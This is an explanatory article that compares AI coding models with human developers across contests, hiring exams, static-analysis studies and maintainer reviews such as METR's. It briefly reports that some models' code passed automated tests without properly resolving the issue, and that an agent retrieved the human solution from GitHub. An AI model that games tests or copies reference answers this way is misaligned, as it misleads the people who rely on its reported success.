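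Jones welcomes RE-Bench, an experiment that compares models with 61 human experts on seven AI research tasks, but objects that the tasks are too hard to represent ordinary development, most of which is mundane. Each expert had eight hours, so most completed only one task, and each task had only about ten people. With numbers this small, a percentile is very imprecise. If a model beats eight people out of ten, a standard 95% confidence interval for the share of similar experts it would beat runs from 44% to 97%, so the model might be slightly below the median expert or close to the top.

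### Programming contests

Programming contests avoid the problem of small samples. Codeforces, a website that runs them, attracts thousands of entrants to a single event. They get a few hours to solve short, self-contained puzzles, and hidden tests check whether each program gives the right answers within limits on time and memory. The site then rates each person on a scale like the one used in chess, where someone rated 400 points above another entrant has odds of about ten to one of finishing ahead of them.

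DeepMind's AlphaCode was the first well-known system to place near the middle of the rankings in programming contests. Li, Choi and colleagues, who built it, reported in 2022 that it ranked on average in the top 54.3% in simulations of ten recent Codeforces contests, each with more than 5,000 entrants. The same performance corresponded to a rating of 1,238, which put it in the top 28% of users who had entered a contest in the previous six months. For each problem, AlphaCode generated a very large number of programs, filtered them, and submitted up to ten.

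The same AlphaCode programs ranked slightly below the median contest entrant but well above the median recent user. One likely reason is that people who compete every week appear in many contests but only once in the list of users. If they are also stronger than occasional entrants, the field in a typical contest will be harder to beat than the list. Li, Choi and colleagues described the recent users as a small and selected part of all programmers.

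Later models' ratings rose quickly. OpenAI used simulated Codeforces contests to estimate ratings for several of its models, and Google reported a rating for Gemini 3 Deep Think in February 2026.

| Model | Reported | Rating | Percentile of Codeforces competitors |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 2024 | 808 | 11th |
| o1 | 2024 | 1,673 | 89th |
| o3 | 2025 | 2,724 | 99.8th |
| Gemini 3 Deep Think | 2026 | 3,455 | not given |

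A model at the 99.8th percentile can gain at most 0.2 percentile points, but its rating can keep rising. Gemini 3 Deep Think is rated 731 points above o3, which would mean odds of about 67 to 1 in its favor if the two companies' tests are comparable.

Converting a model's rank among contest entrants into a rank among all developers requires knowing how it compares with developers who never enter. Suppose 2% of developers enter contests and a model beats 89% of them. Those it beats make up about 1.8% of all developers (0.02 × 89%), and the rest of its percentile depends on how many of the other 98% it beats. The model would probably beat most non-entrants at contest puzzles, since few of them practise. That wouldn't show that it would beat them at their own jobs, because contest puzzles come with complete instructions and the scores don't depend on whether anyone can maintain the program.

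The 2025 results came from official events with much stronger human competitors. In September, OpenAI and Google entered the World Finals of the International Collegiate Programming Contest (ICPC), where 139 university teams, each with three students and one computer, had five hours to solve 12 problems. OpenAI's system solved all 12, getting 11 right on the first submission and the hardest on the ninth. Google's Gemini 2.5 Deep Think solved 10, and the best human team solved 11.

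AtCoder, a Japanese contest site, held its World Tour Finals in July 2025. In one event, entrants had ten hours to get the best score they could on a single optimisation problem that had no perfect answer. AtCoder invited about a dozen people based on their results over the previous year. OpenAI's system beat all of them except Przemysław Dębiak, a Polish programmer, who won. In December, an agent from Sakana AI took first place in an open AtCoder contest of the same general type, ahead of about 800 people.

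The selection of entrants matters less when a model beats some of the best contest programmers in the world. Very few other developers could have done better on those problems, so the model is almost certainly ahead of the median developer at contest programming, whichever population supplies the median. The other limitation remains, because the ICPC scores correct solutions to short problems and AtCoder scored one optimisation problem. Neither event tests much of the work of figuring out what a customer wants or finding a fault in a million lines of old code.

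### Anthropic's take-home exam

A hiring test seems closer to real work, because an employer designs it to predict who will do the job well. Hume, who designed Anthropic's exam for performance engineers, wrote that by May 2025 more than half of the applicants would have done better by giving the whole exam to Claude 3.7 Sonnet. Six months later, Anthropic announced Claude Opus 4.5's record score.

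Both results are ranks among people who applied for one specialised job at one company. These applicants were probably stronger on this exam than developers in general, since most developers have never counted clock cycles and even a good web developer might do badly. But an applicant pool leaves out people who are happy in their jobs, and may include some who have applied to many companies without success. Nobody can say how the applicants' median compares with that of working performance engineers unless a group of those engineers takes the same exam.

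A record score also depends on how many people applied. The best score out of 1,000 is usually higher than the best out of 100, even when both groups are equally skilled. Anthropic's claim is therefore impressive as a comparison with the best of a large group, but it doesn't show how the model compares with a typical applicant on other parts of the job. Anthropic pointed out that the exam doesn't test collaboration, communication, or the instincts people develop over years.

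Hume's statement about the median is in some ways more useful to an employer, because it covers ordinary applicants and not only the best one. But an engineer who finishes in the bottom half could still be good at choosing which program is worth speeding up, a skill the exam doesn't test because candidates are told which program to work on.

### When the human baseline uses AI

Anthropic let applicants use AI tools, so its human scores don't measure unaided human performance. Developers everywhere increasingly use these tools too. *AI Coding Adoption Hits 97% but Governance Lags Behind* (Mascellino, 2026) reports that 97% of development teams use AI coding assistants. In November, *Nearly all software teams admit to shipping AI-generated code* (Cawley, 2026) reported that nearly all teams release AI-generated code to users. Cawley's article may draw on *81% of Software Teams Have Merged AI-Written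 Code They Didn't Fully Understand* (2026), a survey published eight days earlier by TestMu AI, which sells testing tools.

A team counts as a user even if only one of its ten members uses AI, so these figures don't show how much of the code is AI-written. In Sonar's *State of Code Developer Survey report* (2026), developers estimated that AI had written or helped to write 42% of the code they committed (saved to a shared code base). According to Built In's *96 Percent of Developers Don’t Trust AI-Generated Code. What Now?*, the survey covered more than 1,100 developers at enterprises. Sauce Labs' *The enterprise AI code verification crisis* (2026) surveyed 400 executives and engineering leaders in the United States and found that 83% of organisations run production code that is more than 10% AI-generated.

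Sonar, Sauce Labs and TestMu AI sell tools for checking code, so they have an interest in showing that companies need such tools. Like everyone else, they also have no complete list of developers to sample from. The exact percentages are therefore uncertain, but the surveys consistently indicate that AI-assisted work is now normal.

AI has also changed how human code is checked. *AI coding agents are reviewing their own code* (Kerner, 2026) describes a survey of 377 engineers and engineering leaders in the United States and Europe, sponsored by the code-review company CodeRabbit. Half said each developer now opens at least 25% more pull requests than before the team adopted AI tools. Only 26% were very confident that they understood AI-written changes as thoroughly as human-written ones, and 47% said their organisations rely on AI agents to review code that the same agents wrote.

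Researchers who want an unaided human baseline have three main options, each with a drawback. They can use old records, such as those from the Personal Software Process course, but these describe people who worked with the tools of twenty years ago. They can recruit developers who never use AI, but few are left and they may be unusual in other ways. Or they can ask ordinary developers to switch off their AI tools for the test, but those developers would be working in an unfamiliar way, and some may be out of practice at tasks they normally hand to a model.

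Treating recent code from a public site as human-written is even riskier. Suppose unaided developers leave 30 defects per thousand lines and a model leaves 40. If the model wrote 42% of the code labeled human, that code will have 0.58 × 30 + 0.42 × 40 = 34.2 defects per thousand lines. The measured gap shrinks from 10 to 5.8, although neither the developers nor the model changed. Code that a person wrote with some help from AI would probably have a defect rate between the two, so the true distortion could be smaller.

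Researchers can also let people use AI and report which model and tools they had. This describes working developers much better, but the baseline rises with every new model. On a test like Anthropic's, applicants with access to the latest model can submit its answer, so they have little reason to score below what the model achieves alone. A model that beats the median applicant one year may only match the median a year later, when applicants are using it too.

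## How does AI code compare with published open-source code?

The largest comparisons use open-source code as their human baseline because anyone can download it. In the biggest of them, several older or smaller models had security findings in more of their Python and Java functions than human developers did, while the results in C were mixed. A newer model, Claude Opus 4.8, came close to the human developers on ordinary defects but still had more security findings. But AI code that developers had accepted into their projects had fewer findings per line than older human code from the same projects.

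### The same function from a person and a model

In *What is the Difference Between Me and You?*, Improta, Liguori and Cotroneo (2026) compared 787,562 human-written functions with AI models' versions of them. A function is a named piece of a program that does one job, such as reading a settings file. The human-written functions (285,249 in Python, 221,795 in Java and 280,518 in C) came from about 34,000 GitHub projects.

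Each human-written function had a docstring, a short description of what it does. The researchers gave the models this description and the function's signature, which lists its name and inputs. Each model then wrote the rest in one go, without seeing the human author's code or any other part of the project.

DeepSeek-Coder, Qwen2.5-Coder and an OpenAI model each wrote a version of every function. The OpenAI model was gpt-3.5-turbo, an early ChatGPT model, for Python and Java, and gpt-oss-20B, a small model that anyone can download, for C. All four models are old or small by 2026 standards, so the main results are weak evidence about current frontier models.

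### What the tools looked for

The researchers checked the code without running it, using the static-analysis tools Pylint for Python, PMD for Java and Clang-Tidy for C. They turned off the rules about style and documentation, which left 350 rules for Python, 226 for Java and 258 for C. To compare the languages, they sorted these rules into six classes from Orthogonal Defect Classification, which groups defects by the kind of change needed to fix them.

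| Class | What the fix changes | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Assignment | How a variable gets its value | Using a variable before it has a value |
| Algorithm | The steps of the computation | A loop that never ends |
| Interface | How the function works with other code | Calling a function without a required input |
| Checking | How the code handles errors | Catching an error and doing nothing about it |
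| Timing | How tasks that run at once share data | A call that is unsafe when several tasks use it |
| Function, class or object | How the code is organised | Storing data in a class that should only hold settings |

The defect categories don't match perfectly across languages. For example, the study classifies an unused function input as an assignment defect in Python but as a function, class or object defect in C.

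A fourth tool, Semgrep, looked for security weaknesses and rated their severity. The researchers grouped its findings by the Common Weakness Enumeration, a public catalogue of the kinds of weakness attackers can exploit.

The researchers inspected a random selection of findings and saw no systematic errors, but they didn't measure how often each tool was wrong. They argue that false alarms should affect every author equally, but this may not hold when a rule mostly flags one author's style. For example, Python programmers put an underscore before the names of a class's internal parts, and Pylint warns when other code uses those parts. This warning made up 202,259 of the 429,247 defect findings in human Python code, although Improta and colleagues note that programmers often use internal parts this way on purpose.

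### Results for each function

The table gives the share of functions with at least one finding of each kind, and the average length of a function.

| Language | Author | Average lines | With a defect finding | With a security finding |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Python | Human | 12.8 | 55.5% | 5.55% |
| Python | gpt-3.5-turbo | 6.8 | 38.7% | 8.02% |
| Python | DeepSeek | 5.7 | 61.0% | 8.02% |
| Python | Qwen | 7.2 | 62.5% | 5.72% |
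| Java | Human | 14.1 | 34.3% | 3.00% |
| Java | gpt-3.5-turbo | 9.0 | 35.3% | 8.18% |
| Java | DeepSeek | 7.6 | 69.9% | 19.56% |
| Java | Qwen | 6.8 | 27.2% | 6.14% |
| C | Human | 26.4 | 45.9% | 8.90% |
| C | gpt-oss-20B | 14.5 | 42.4% | 9.38% |
| C | DeepSeek | 7.1 | 49.3% | 9.11% |
| C | Qwen | 12.5 | 46.0% | 6.72% |

In every language, the human-written code has more defects than the best model's code and fewer than the worst model's. Averaging across the models can hide this. *Human-Written vs. AI-Generated Code* (Cotroneo, Improta and Liguori, 2025), an earlier version of the study that did not include C, reported that models produced on average about 4,000 fewer defective Python functions than people. But only gpt-3.5-turbo produced fewer than people, by about 48,000. DeepSeek produced about 16,000 more and Qwen about 20,000 more.

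The kinds of defect also differed. The most common finding in human Java code was too many branches, or points where the program chooses between paths. The models' code more often accepted inputs that it never used. This happened about 213,000 times in Qwen's Python code and 27,000 times in the human code.

Some findings are weak evidence of how well either the human or the model writes code. In C, about 86,000 of the 224,585 defect findings in human code were for two neighbouring function inputs of the same type, which another programmer could easily swap by mistake. The function's signature determines the order and types of its inputs, and the researchers gave the models that signature.

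Every model did worse on security than the human authors in Python and Java, although Qwen was only slightly worse in Python. A common weakness in the models' Python code was command injection, which can let an attacker run commands on someone else's computer. Semgrep found it 13,419 times in gpt-3.5-turbo's code and 2,243 times in the human code. In DeepSeek's Java code, 62% of the security findings involved either debugging code left in the program or private information written to logs.

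In C, the human code had the most high-severity findings (13,565), followed by DeepSeek (11,491), Qwen (6,580) and gpt-oss-20B (5,941). Most of the human total came from buffer overflows, in which a program writes past the end of the memory set aside for its data. All three models had fewer buffer overflows than the human code but more race conditions, in which the result depends on which of two actions happens first. In Java, the human code had 889 high-severity findings, while Qwen had 1.6 times as many and DeepSeek had 10.9 times as many.

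Failed answers can make a model look safer than it is, because an empty function has no security findings. In C, 16.2% of Qwen's answers were empty or invalid, compared with 4.1% of the human functions. Excluding these raises Qwen's rate of security findings from 6.7% to 8.0% and the human rate from 8.9% to 9.3%. Qwen's rate is still lower, but the gap shrinks from 2.2 to 1.3 percentage points.

### Results for each line

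The human functions were about twice as long as the models', and a longer function has more places for errors. Multiplying the number of functions by their average length gives a rough line count for each author, which can be used to calculate the number of findings per thousand lines.

| Findings per thousand lines | Human | OpenAI model | DeepSeek | Qwen |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Python, defects | 118 | 95 | 198 | 279 |
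| Python, security | 7 | 21 | 25 | 17 |
| Java, defects | 65 | 81 | 144 | 81 |
| Java, security | 4 | 15 | 45 | 14 |
| C, defects | 30 | 47 | 141 | 68 |
| C, security | 8 | 12 | 25 | 11 |
| C, high-severity security | 1.8 | 1.5 | 5.8 | 1.9 |

These rates are approximate, especially for DeepSeek, which often returned no code and sometimes wrote extra code outside the function. The human Python rate of 118 counts a tool's warnings, so it isn't comparable with the 120 logged mistakes from the Personal Software Process course.

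Per line, the human code does better than every model on almost every row. One exception is high-severity findings in C, where the human code's large total mostly reflects its length. Its rate is about the same as Qwen's and only slightly above gpt-oss-20B's. The other exception is Python defects, but that result depends on the warning about underscores. Without that warning, the human rate falls to 62 and gpt-3.5-turbo's to about 92, so the human code does better.

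Neither way of counting faults is always right. Suppose two programmers write a function that splits a restaurant bill, and only one adds a check for a party of zero guests. The check takes a few more lines, and a tool might flag a fault in them. Counting per function then favours the programmer who left the check out. But if both functions do the whole job, the user needs only one and should prefer the one with fewer faults in total, whatever its length.

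Improta and colleagues think the models' functions were short because they left out error handling, input checks and unusual cases. They couldn't confirm this because they had no tests to show whether the functions worked. A model with fewer findings per function may therefore have written better code or only less complete code.

Length also explains much of the apparent link between complicated code and defects. In human Java code, the correlation between the number of branches and the number of defects was 0.49, on a scale where 0 means no relationship and 1 means the two always rise together. Adjusting for length reduced it to 0.13. After the same adjustment, the maintainability index, a popular score that rewards short and simple code, had almost no relationship with defects. The models' code scored better than the human code on this index in every language, but this is weak evidence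 that the models' code would be easier to maintain.

### A newer model on harder tasks

To see whether newer models have the same problems, the researchers also tested Claude Opus 4.8, which Anthropic released in May 2026. They used 600 tasks from CQBench, a benchmark of 27,346 tasks they had built from the main study. A task qualified if at least two of the older models had three or more findings each and shared a type of defect or security weakness. Claude wrote one answer per task from the same kind of description and signature, with no instructions about quality or security.

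| 200 tasks in each language | Human | Claude Opus 4.8 |
|---|---|---|
| Python, with a defect finding | 62.0% | 63.0% |
| Python, with a security finding | 15.5% | 28.0% |
| Python, with a high-severity security finding | 1.5% | 7.5% |
| Java, with a defect finding | 57.5% | 64.5% |
| Java, with a security finding | 12.5% | 16.0% |
| Java, with a high-severity security finding | 2.5% | 2.5% |
| C, with a defect finding | 72.0% | 68.5% |
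| C, with a security finding | 40.0% | 46.5% |
| C, with a high-severity security finding | 15.0% | 14.0% |

Claude's code had 933 defect findings in total, close to the 947 in the human code. Its functions were also much closer to human length than the older models' were, averaging 99% of the human length in Python, 95% in Java and 79% in C. Per line, Claude's code had about 15% fewer defect findings than the human code in Python, and a little over 20% more in Java and C.

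Claude's code did worse on security. Across all three languages, 30.2% of its functions had a security finding, compared with 22.7% of the human ones. In Python, 56 of Claude's functions and 31 of the human ones had findings, a difference too large to put down to chance. The difference in C is borderline, and the one in Java (32 functions against 25) could easily be chance.

The researchers chose tasks that had caused trouble for earlier models, so these rates don't describe ordinary code. The tasks were harder for people too. In Java, 57.5% of the human-written functions had a defect finding, compared with 34.3% in the full collection. But the selection probably still puts Claude at a disadvantage. A model that learned from similar public code may have the same weaknesses as the older models, and on 62.8% of the tasks, Claude's code had the same type of problem that had put the task in the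 benchmark. The researchers didn't similarly select tasks on which people had done badly. Claude might therefore compare better with the human authors on a random sample of functions.

The test also didn't check whether Claude's functions worked. To count as clean, an answer had to have no findings, keep the requested signature, and reach at least a tenth of the human function's length or complexity. This excludes nearly empty answers, but a clean function, whether Claude's or a human's, could still give the wrong result. By this measure, 27.5% of Claude's Python functions were clean, compared with 31.5% of the human ones.

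Claude also had much less information than the human authors about the project the code was for. It was given only the function's description and signature, while someone who works on a project can see which other functions are available, where the inputs come from and whether another part of the program has already checked them. A coding agent can usually read the rest of the project and run its tests, so this comparison probably makes Claude's code look worse than it would be in everyday use.

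Claude may also have been trained on some of the human functions, because they were on public websites. If it reproduced them, its code would look more like the human code than it would on a new task, which would bias the comparison in Claude's favour.

### AI code that developers kept

Studies of finished projects can show what AI code looks like after developers have chosen what to keep and edited it. In *A Large-Scale Comprehensive Measurement of AI-Generated Code in Real-World Repositories*, Mao, Zhao and colleagues (2026) searched GitHub for comments that credited a tool such as ChatGPT with writing the code. When they checked a sample by hand, the AI label was right for 87 of 100 functions and 98 of 100 whole files.

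The researchers compared each piece of AI code with one or two pieces of human code from the same project. The human code was in the same language and usually within 20% of the AI code's length. It predated the project's first known AI code, so most of it was probably written without AI. The researchers found matches for 36,855 AI-written functions and similar pieces, and for 7,471 AI-written files.

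The static-analysis tool CodeQL produced 10.04 alerts per thousand lines of AI code and 13.56 per thousand lines of human code. The rates of high-risk alerts were almost equal, at 0.51 and 0.52. About half of the human alerts and 45% of the AI alerts were for unused or ineffective code. Without those, the rates would be roughly 5.6 for AI code and 6.6 for human code, a smaller gap.

The results by language are almost the reverse of those from the study of matched functions. The AI code had fewer high-risk alerts per line than the human code in Python and Java, but more in C. The two studies used different security tools and different models, which could explain some of the reversal.

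The results probably also depend on when researchers examined the code. Improta and colleagues compared models' first drafts with published human code, which developers had often had time to test and correct. Mao and colleagues compared AI and human code that had both been published. Developers had already rejected some of the AI code and may have corrected the rest, so their results reflect people working with AI rather than a model on its own.

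Developers may also have given AI the easier jobs. The AI changes were smaller than the human ones, and 62% of them came in the 30 days before a release, compared with 69% of the human changes. This would make sense if developers avoided AI for the most sensitive work. No function had both an AI and a human version, so matching by length can't show whether the jobs were equally difficult.

Developers also changed the AI code more often than the human code in the 30 and 90 days after adding it, and it took longer to stabilize. Fixes were slightly more common too. Most of this extra work came from a small share of the changes, so typical AI code may have needed little or none. Still, code that triggers few alerts when developers add it may take a lot of work to maintain.

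Studies that rely on comments miss any AI code that developers didn't label, and developers who do label it may be unusually careful. *Debt Behind the AI Boom* (Liu, Widyasari and colleagues, 2026) uses a more reliable sign, the names that some AI tools leave in the records of Git, the system that tracks changes to a project. The researchers found such records in more than 6,000 projects and ran static analysis on the code before and after each change. This shows which problems came in with the AI code, but not how many a person would have introduced doing the same job.

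### Programs that work but leave things out

If both sides have to pass the same tests, neither can look good just by leaving out required features. *Can LLMs Produce Better Object-Oriented Designs than Human-Involved Development?* did this, but its human baseline was postgraduate students rather than open-source authors. Students and models wrote Java programs for Kalah, a board game in which players move seeds between pits. The study kept only programs that passed all 19 tests, each of which ran a complete game.

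The study compared 93 student programs from 2021, before AI coding tools were widely available, and 57 from 2024 with programs written by GPT-5.4, Gemini 2.5 Pro and a preview of Gemini 3.1 Pro. Each model wrote the program 90 times for each of three prompts, with up to five chances to fix failed tests. The main comparison used the prompt with the most detailed design advice, because the students' course also stressed good design.

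In object-oriented programming, developers divide a program into classes, which describe kinds of things and what they can do. A clear Kalah program might have separate classes for the board, the players and the pits. The researchers identified six such concepts in the game's rules and checked how many had their own class.

| Programs | Typical (median) number of concepts, out of 6 | Programs with a class for "house", one kind of pit |
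|---|---|---|
| Students, 2021 | 5 | 78% |
| Students, 2024 | 4 | 63% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 3 | 19% |
| GPT-5.4 | 3 | 0% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro preview | 2 | 12% |

The models' programs worked, but they tended to put more of the game into fewer classes. The largest class typically held 41% to 52% of the code in the models' programs, compared with 31% in the 2021 student programs. A developer who wanted to change how houses work might have to search through one large class that also handled several other parts of the game.

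Code from GPT-5.4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro had fewer code smells per thousand lines than code from either group of students, while code from Gemini 3.1 Pro had more. Code smells are patterns that often make code harder to change, such as an overlong block of instructions. Design advice in the prompt made a large difference. GPT-5.4's code typically had 71 code smells per thousand lines with no design advice and 16 with detailed advice, so testing it with only the basic prompt would have made it look much worse.

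These results come from one small assignment, and some people might prefer a shorter program with fewer classes. But the results show that a program can pass every test and have few warnings, yet still lack parts that would make it easier to understand.

### Problems in each pull request

*Our new report* (2025), from the code-review company CodeRabbit, covered 470 pull requests to open-source projects, 320 written with AI help and 150 without. It found an average of 10.83 issues per pull request in the AI-assisted group and 6.45 in the human-only group, a ratio of about 1.7.

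The issues included inconsistent names and formatting as well as logic errors, so the 10.83 figure counts more than bugs. Readability problems showed the largest overall difference and were more than three times as common in AI pull requests. Logic and correctness problems were 75% more common. CodeRabbit says a few AI pull requests had very large numbers of issues, so the difference between typical pull requests could be smaller.

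CodeRabbit counted issues per pull request and mentions no adjustment for size in its summary. Adjusting for size could change the result completely, because AI pull requests tend to be larger. Jellyfish, which sells software for tracking developers' work, reports in *Better Code, or Just Bigger?* that they are 18% larger. Kodus, which like CodeRabbit sells review tools, found in *State of AI Code Review 2026* (2026) that AI pull requests were 2.6 times as large as human-only ones and had 1.6 times as many findings. The AI code therefore had nearly 40% fewer findings per line.

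The next table shows how CodeRabbit's ratio would change with the size of the AI pull requests in its sample.

| Size of AI pull requests compared with human ones | Issues per line compared with human ones |
|---|---|
| The same | 1.68 times |
| 18% larger | 1.42 times |
| 68% larger | equal |
| 2.6 times as large | 0.65 times |

CodeRabbit's AI pull requests could therefore have more or fewer issues per line than the human ones, so the count per pull request doesn't show that AI makes more mistakes in the same amount of code. The count is still useful to reviewers, who have to deal with every issue in a pull request.

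The human baseline is also uncertain. CodeRabbit looked for signs of AI help in pull requests and counted the rest as human-written, though it acknowledges that some of those may have involved AI. If 30% of them did, and those had the AI average of 10.83 issues, the rest would average about 4.6 and the ratio would rise to 2.4. Mislabeling would therefore understate the difference, while ignoring size would probably exaggerate it. CodeRabbit also has a commercial interest in the result, since its article recommends buying its review tool.

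### How good is a "published open-source author"?

The typical function in the study of 787,562 functions is probably better than the typical function among all the code people write. The Python and Java functions came from a collection drawn from public GitHub projects, starting with the most popular. Every function had a written description, which much everyday code lacks, and the researchers kept only C functions with fairly long descriptions. The study therefore probably includes few beginners' exercises or abandoned experiments.

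It is harder to say whether these authors are above or below the median paid developer. Some open-source authors are paid professionals and others are students or hobbyists, and the study has no information about their jobs or experience. Popularity also isn't a reliable sign of quality, because people may use a project for its features without reading its code.

The study also doesn't group the baseline functions by author, so it can't identify the median author or the weakest fifth. The Java functions came from only 4,296 projects, or about 52 functions per project, so a few productive developers could have shaped much of the result.

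Many of the functions had probably also been through testing, review or years of use before the researchers collected them, while the models had one attempt. The "published open-source author" baseline is therefore ordinary documented code from fairly popular projects, after any checking it received. Beating that baseline would be a good result for a model's first draft, but neither a win nor a loss would show whether the model is better or worse than the median developer.

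## How does AI work fare when experts judge it beside human work?

When maintainers don't know who wrote a change, they accept AI-written changes less often than human ones. But in a study by METR, a research organisation that measures what AI systems can do, maintainers also rejected about a third of the human changes that their own projects had once merged. The newest model in that study came out in 2025, so the study is weak evidence about the frontier models of late 2026.

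Expert reviewers can catch problems that tests and static analysis miss, such as a fix that works but duplicates code already in the project. But their judgments vary, and knowing who wrote the code may sway them. A reviewer who distrusts AI might look harder for faults in code labeled as AI-written. In a blind review, researchers hide who wrote the code so that reviewers can't deliberately hold AI and human code to different standards, although reviewers may still guess.

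### METR's study of March 2026

METR's researchers started from SWE-bench Verified, a popular benchmark of 500 issues (mostly bug reports) from 12 open-source projects. Each issue has a human solution that the project merged. A model tries to resolve the issue, and an automatic grader runs tests on its code. METR wanted to know whether maintainers would agree that a model scoring 60% could resolve 60% of such issues in real life.

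Four active maintainers reviewed 296 AI-written pull requests for 95 of the benchmark's issues, along with 47 of the original human solutions. Two of them worked on scikit-learn (a machine-learning library), one on Sphinx (a documentation generator), and one on pytest (a testing tool). The AI-written code came from GPT-5 and four Claude models, the newest of which was Claude 4.5 Sonnet.

The maintainers reviewed the changes on GitHub, as they normally would, in private copies of the projects restored to their earlier state. They knew people had written some of the changes, but not which ones. METR sent the changes in batches, each with at most one solution to any issue. Maintainers were no stricter or more lenient in later batches, when they had often seen the same issue before.

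The review differed from an ordinary one in some ways. The projects' automatic checks no longer ran on such old code, so METR told the maintainers that the changes had passed a set of tests. It also asked them not to reject a change for lacking new tests, because nobody had asked the models to write any. This request made the models' changes easier to accept, as did METR's removal of leftover debugging files.

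If a model's code failed the benchmark's tests, METR counted it as a rejection. This could have understated the models' performance, since a good solution can fail a test. But when maintainers reviewed failed code for 27 issues, they found acceptable work for only one.

### What the 68% means

The maintainers accepted only 68% of the human changes, or about 32 of the 47. But on average they judged the human changes to be about 90% of the way to being mergeable, and they put roughly 85% of them at least 80% of the way there. METR concludes that the last step to acceptance depends partly on the reviewer's taste.

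A model whose work was as good as this human code would therefore score about 68%, not 100%. To allow for this, METR divides each model's acceptance rate by 68%. If the maintainers accept a model's work on 34% of the issues, its adjusted score is 34/68, or 50%, which means they accept its work half as often as the human work.

On average, the models' acceptance rate was 35 percentage points below their score on the automatic tests, or 24 points below after the adjustment. These gaps imply that the models passed the tests on about 58% of the issues and that maintainers accepted their work on about 23%, which the adjustment raises to about a third.

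The maintainers rejected roughly 60% of the AI changes that had passed the tests. They also rejected 32% of the human code, which had passed the tests too and which their projects had been willing to ship. Because even the human code was often rejected, the difference of about 28 points is a better measure of how far the models fell short than the 60% rate alone.

The 68% is uncertain because it comes from only 47 changes. A standard 95% confidence interval runs from about 54% to 80%, so a model with a raw score of 34% could have an adjusted score from 43% to 63%. METR's published margins of error don't include this uncertainty. The adjusted gap may also depend on the individual reviewers. It was 18 points for scikit-learn and 23 for Sphinx, but 43 for pytest, where one maintainer did all the reviewing.

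METR also warns that the study did not compare people and models under equal conditions. The developers could revise their code after reviewers' feedback, and the study used the version their projects finally merged. The models had one attempt and no feedback. The 68% therefore applies to finished human work, not first drafts. A fairer test would send maintainers the developers' first drafts or let the models respond to a round of comments.

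### Why maintainers rejected the code

The maintainers gave a main reason for each rejection. Some changes didn't resolve the issue or contained bugs, even though they had passed the tests. Others resolved it but broke something else in the project. Still others worked but had poor code quality, such as code that was much longer than necessary or ignored the project's conventions.

Maintainers' reasons for rejecting code varied by model. Claude 3.7 Sonnet passed far more tests than Claude 3.5 Sonnet, but maintainers also found more cases where its code passed the tests without properly resolving the issue. Maintainers accepted Claude 4 Opus's code hardly more often than Claude 3.7 Sonnet's, but many of its failures were less serious, because work that would previously have failed the tests was now faulted only for code quality. Claude 4.5 Sonnet improved mainly in code quality, and GPT-5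 was much weaker in that area than the Claude models.

A company that wants a quick fix for an internal tool might accept some of the code that these maintainers rejected for its style, but it would be less likely to accept a fix that broke another feature. An acceptance rate counts both problems equally, so the reasons for rejection matter to anyone whose standards differ from those of a large open-source project.

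Objections to small details don't fully explain the gap. METR repeated the analysis with a lower bar, counting a change as a success if the maintainer thought it was more than 80% of the way to being merged. The models still scored only about half as high as on the automatic tests. The stricter human standard also cut METR's estimate of the length of task that Claude 4.5 Sonnet could complete with a 50% success rate, from about 50 minutes to about 8.

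It is less clear whether newer models were closing the gap. The adjusted acceptance rate rose about 9.6 points a year more slowly than test scores, but the standard error was 5.5 points, so the difference could be due to chance. When METR kept only the models that led the benchmark at their release, the difference fell to 4.1 points with a standard error of 12.1, which is no evidence of a trend in either direction.

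### The smaller study of August 2025

METR had tried a simpler version of the comparison in August 2025. An agent running Claude 3.7 Sonnet attempted 18 issues from two large open-source projects, stdlib-js and Hypothesis. The projects' maintainers had taken between 20 minutes and four hours to resolve each issue, averaging 1.3 hours.

The agent's code passed the maintainers' tests 38% of the time, with a margin of error of 19 points. METR's researchers then read one attempt for each of 15 issues and found none that a project could merge without further work. They excluded several attempts because the agent had found the human solution on GitHub.

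Four of the 15 attempts had passed the tests. All four lacked adequate tests of their own, three had poor documentation, three had formatting or similar errors, and one didn't do the main job correctly. The researchers estimated that a person would need an average of 26 minutes to make each of the four ready to merge, about a third of the time the original maintainers had taken to do the whole job. A model can therefore fail every review and still save time if its user can find and fix the problems quickly.

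This study is much weaker evidence about how models compare with people. The reviewers knew that a model had written the code, they didn't maintain the projects, and they didn't put any human changes through the same review. The sample also had only four test-passing changes. Even if half of all such changes were good enough to merge, a sample of four would contain none about 6% of the time.

The human solutions in the earlier study averaged more than 500 changed lines, compared with about 17 in the later study's March 2026 sample. The agent also had to supply tests, which the maintainers in the later study ignored. The later acceptance rates are therefore higher partly because the tasks were smaller and the requirements looser.

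### Newer models and stricter coding tests

Models have since come close to the maximum score on SWE-bench Verified, the benchmark METR used. Claude Fable 5, which Anthropic released in June 2026, scored 95%, according to Towards AI's *Claude Fable 5 Arrived, Then the US Government Took It Offline*. The best score in METR's sample was far lower, so subtracting 24 points from 95% would only give a guess at Fable 5's acceptance rate.

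The same model did much worse on FrontierCode, a test from the AI company Cognition. Vellum's *Claude Fable 5 & Claude Mythos 5 Benchmarks Explained* describes it as a set of difficult coding tasks on which models must also meet the standards of a production code base, one that real users depend on. On Diamond, the hardest part, Fable 5 scored 29.3%, Claude Opus 4.8 scored 13.4% and GPT-5.5 scored 5.7%.

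These scores are consistent with METR's finding that passing tests is easier than writing code a project would want to keep. But the Diamond tasks are also harder than those in SWE-bench Verified, so the drop from 95% to 29.3% isn't all due to stricter standards. The scores also don't measure how a skilled developer would do on the same tasks, which might be well below 100%.

### The Remote Labor Index

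Another way to set a human standard is to compare a model's work with a professional's finished version of the same job. In *Remote Labor Index*, Mazeika, Gatti and colleagues (2025) did this with 240 freelance projects. The Center for AI Safety, a research non-profit, ran the study with Scale AI, which supplies data for training and testing models.

Most of the projects came from freelancers on Upwork, a website where clients hire people for remote work. The researchers recruited 358 freelancers, who had worked an average of 2,341 hours on the site. The median project took 11.5 hours and cost $200, though some took more than 100 hours and cost over $10,000. Each project includes the client's instructions, any files the freelancer needed, and the freelancer's finished work.

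For each project, an agent gets the same instructions and files as the freelancer. Three evaluators then compare the agent's work with the freelancer's and decide by majority whether a reasonable client would accept it as at least equally good. The agent's automation rate is the share of projects on which it succeeds.

The evaluators know which version is the human reference, so this review is not blind. They are told not to penalise the agent for a small flaw or omission if the freelancer's work has a similar one. They agreed with each other 94.4% of the time, but most of the agents' work had obvious faults, such as corrupted files or an eight-second video where the client had asked for eight minutes. Mazeika and colleagues expect agreement to fall as the agents' work improves.

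| Results reported | Agent or model | Automation rate |
|---|---|---|
| October 2025 | Manus | 2.5% |
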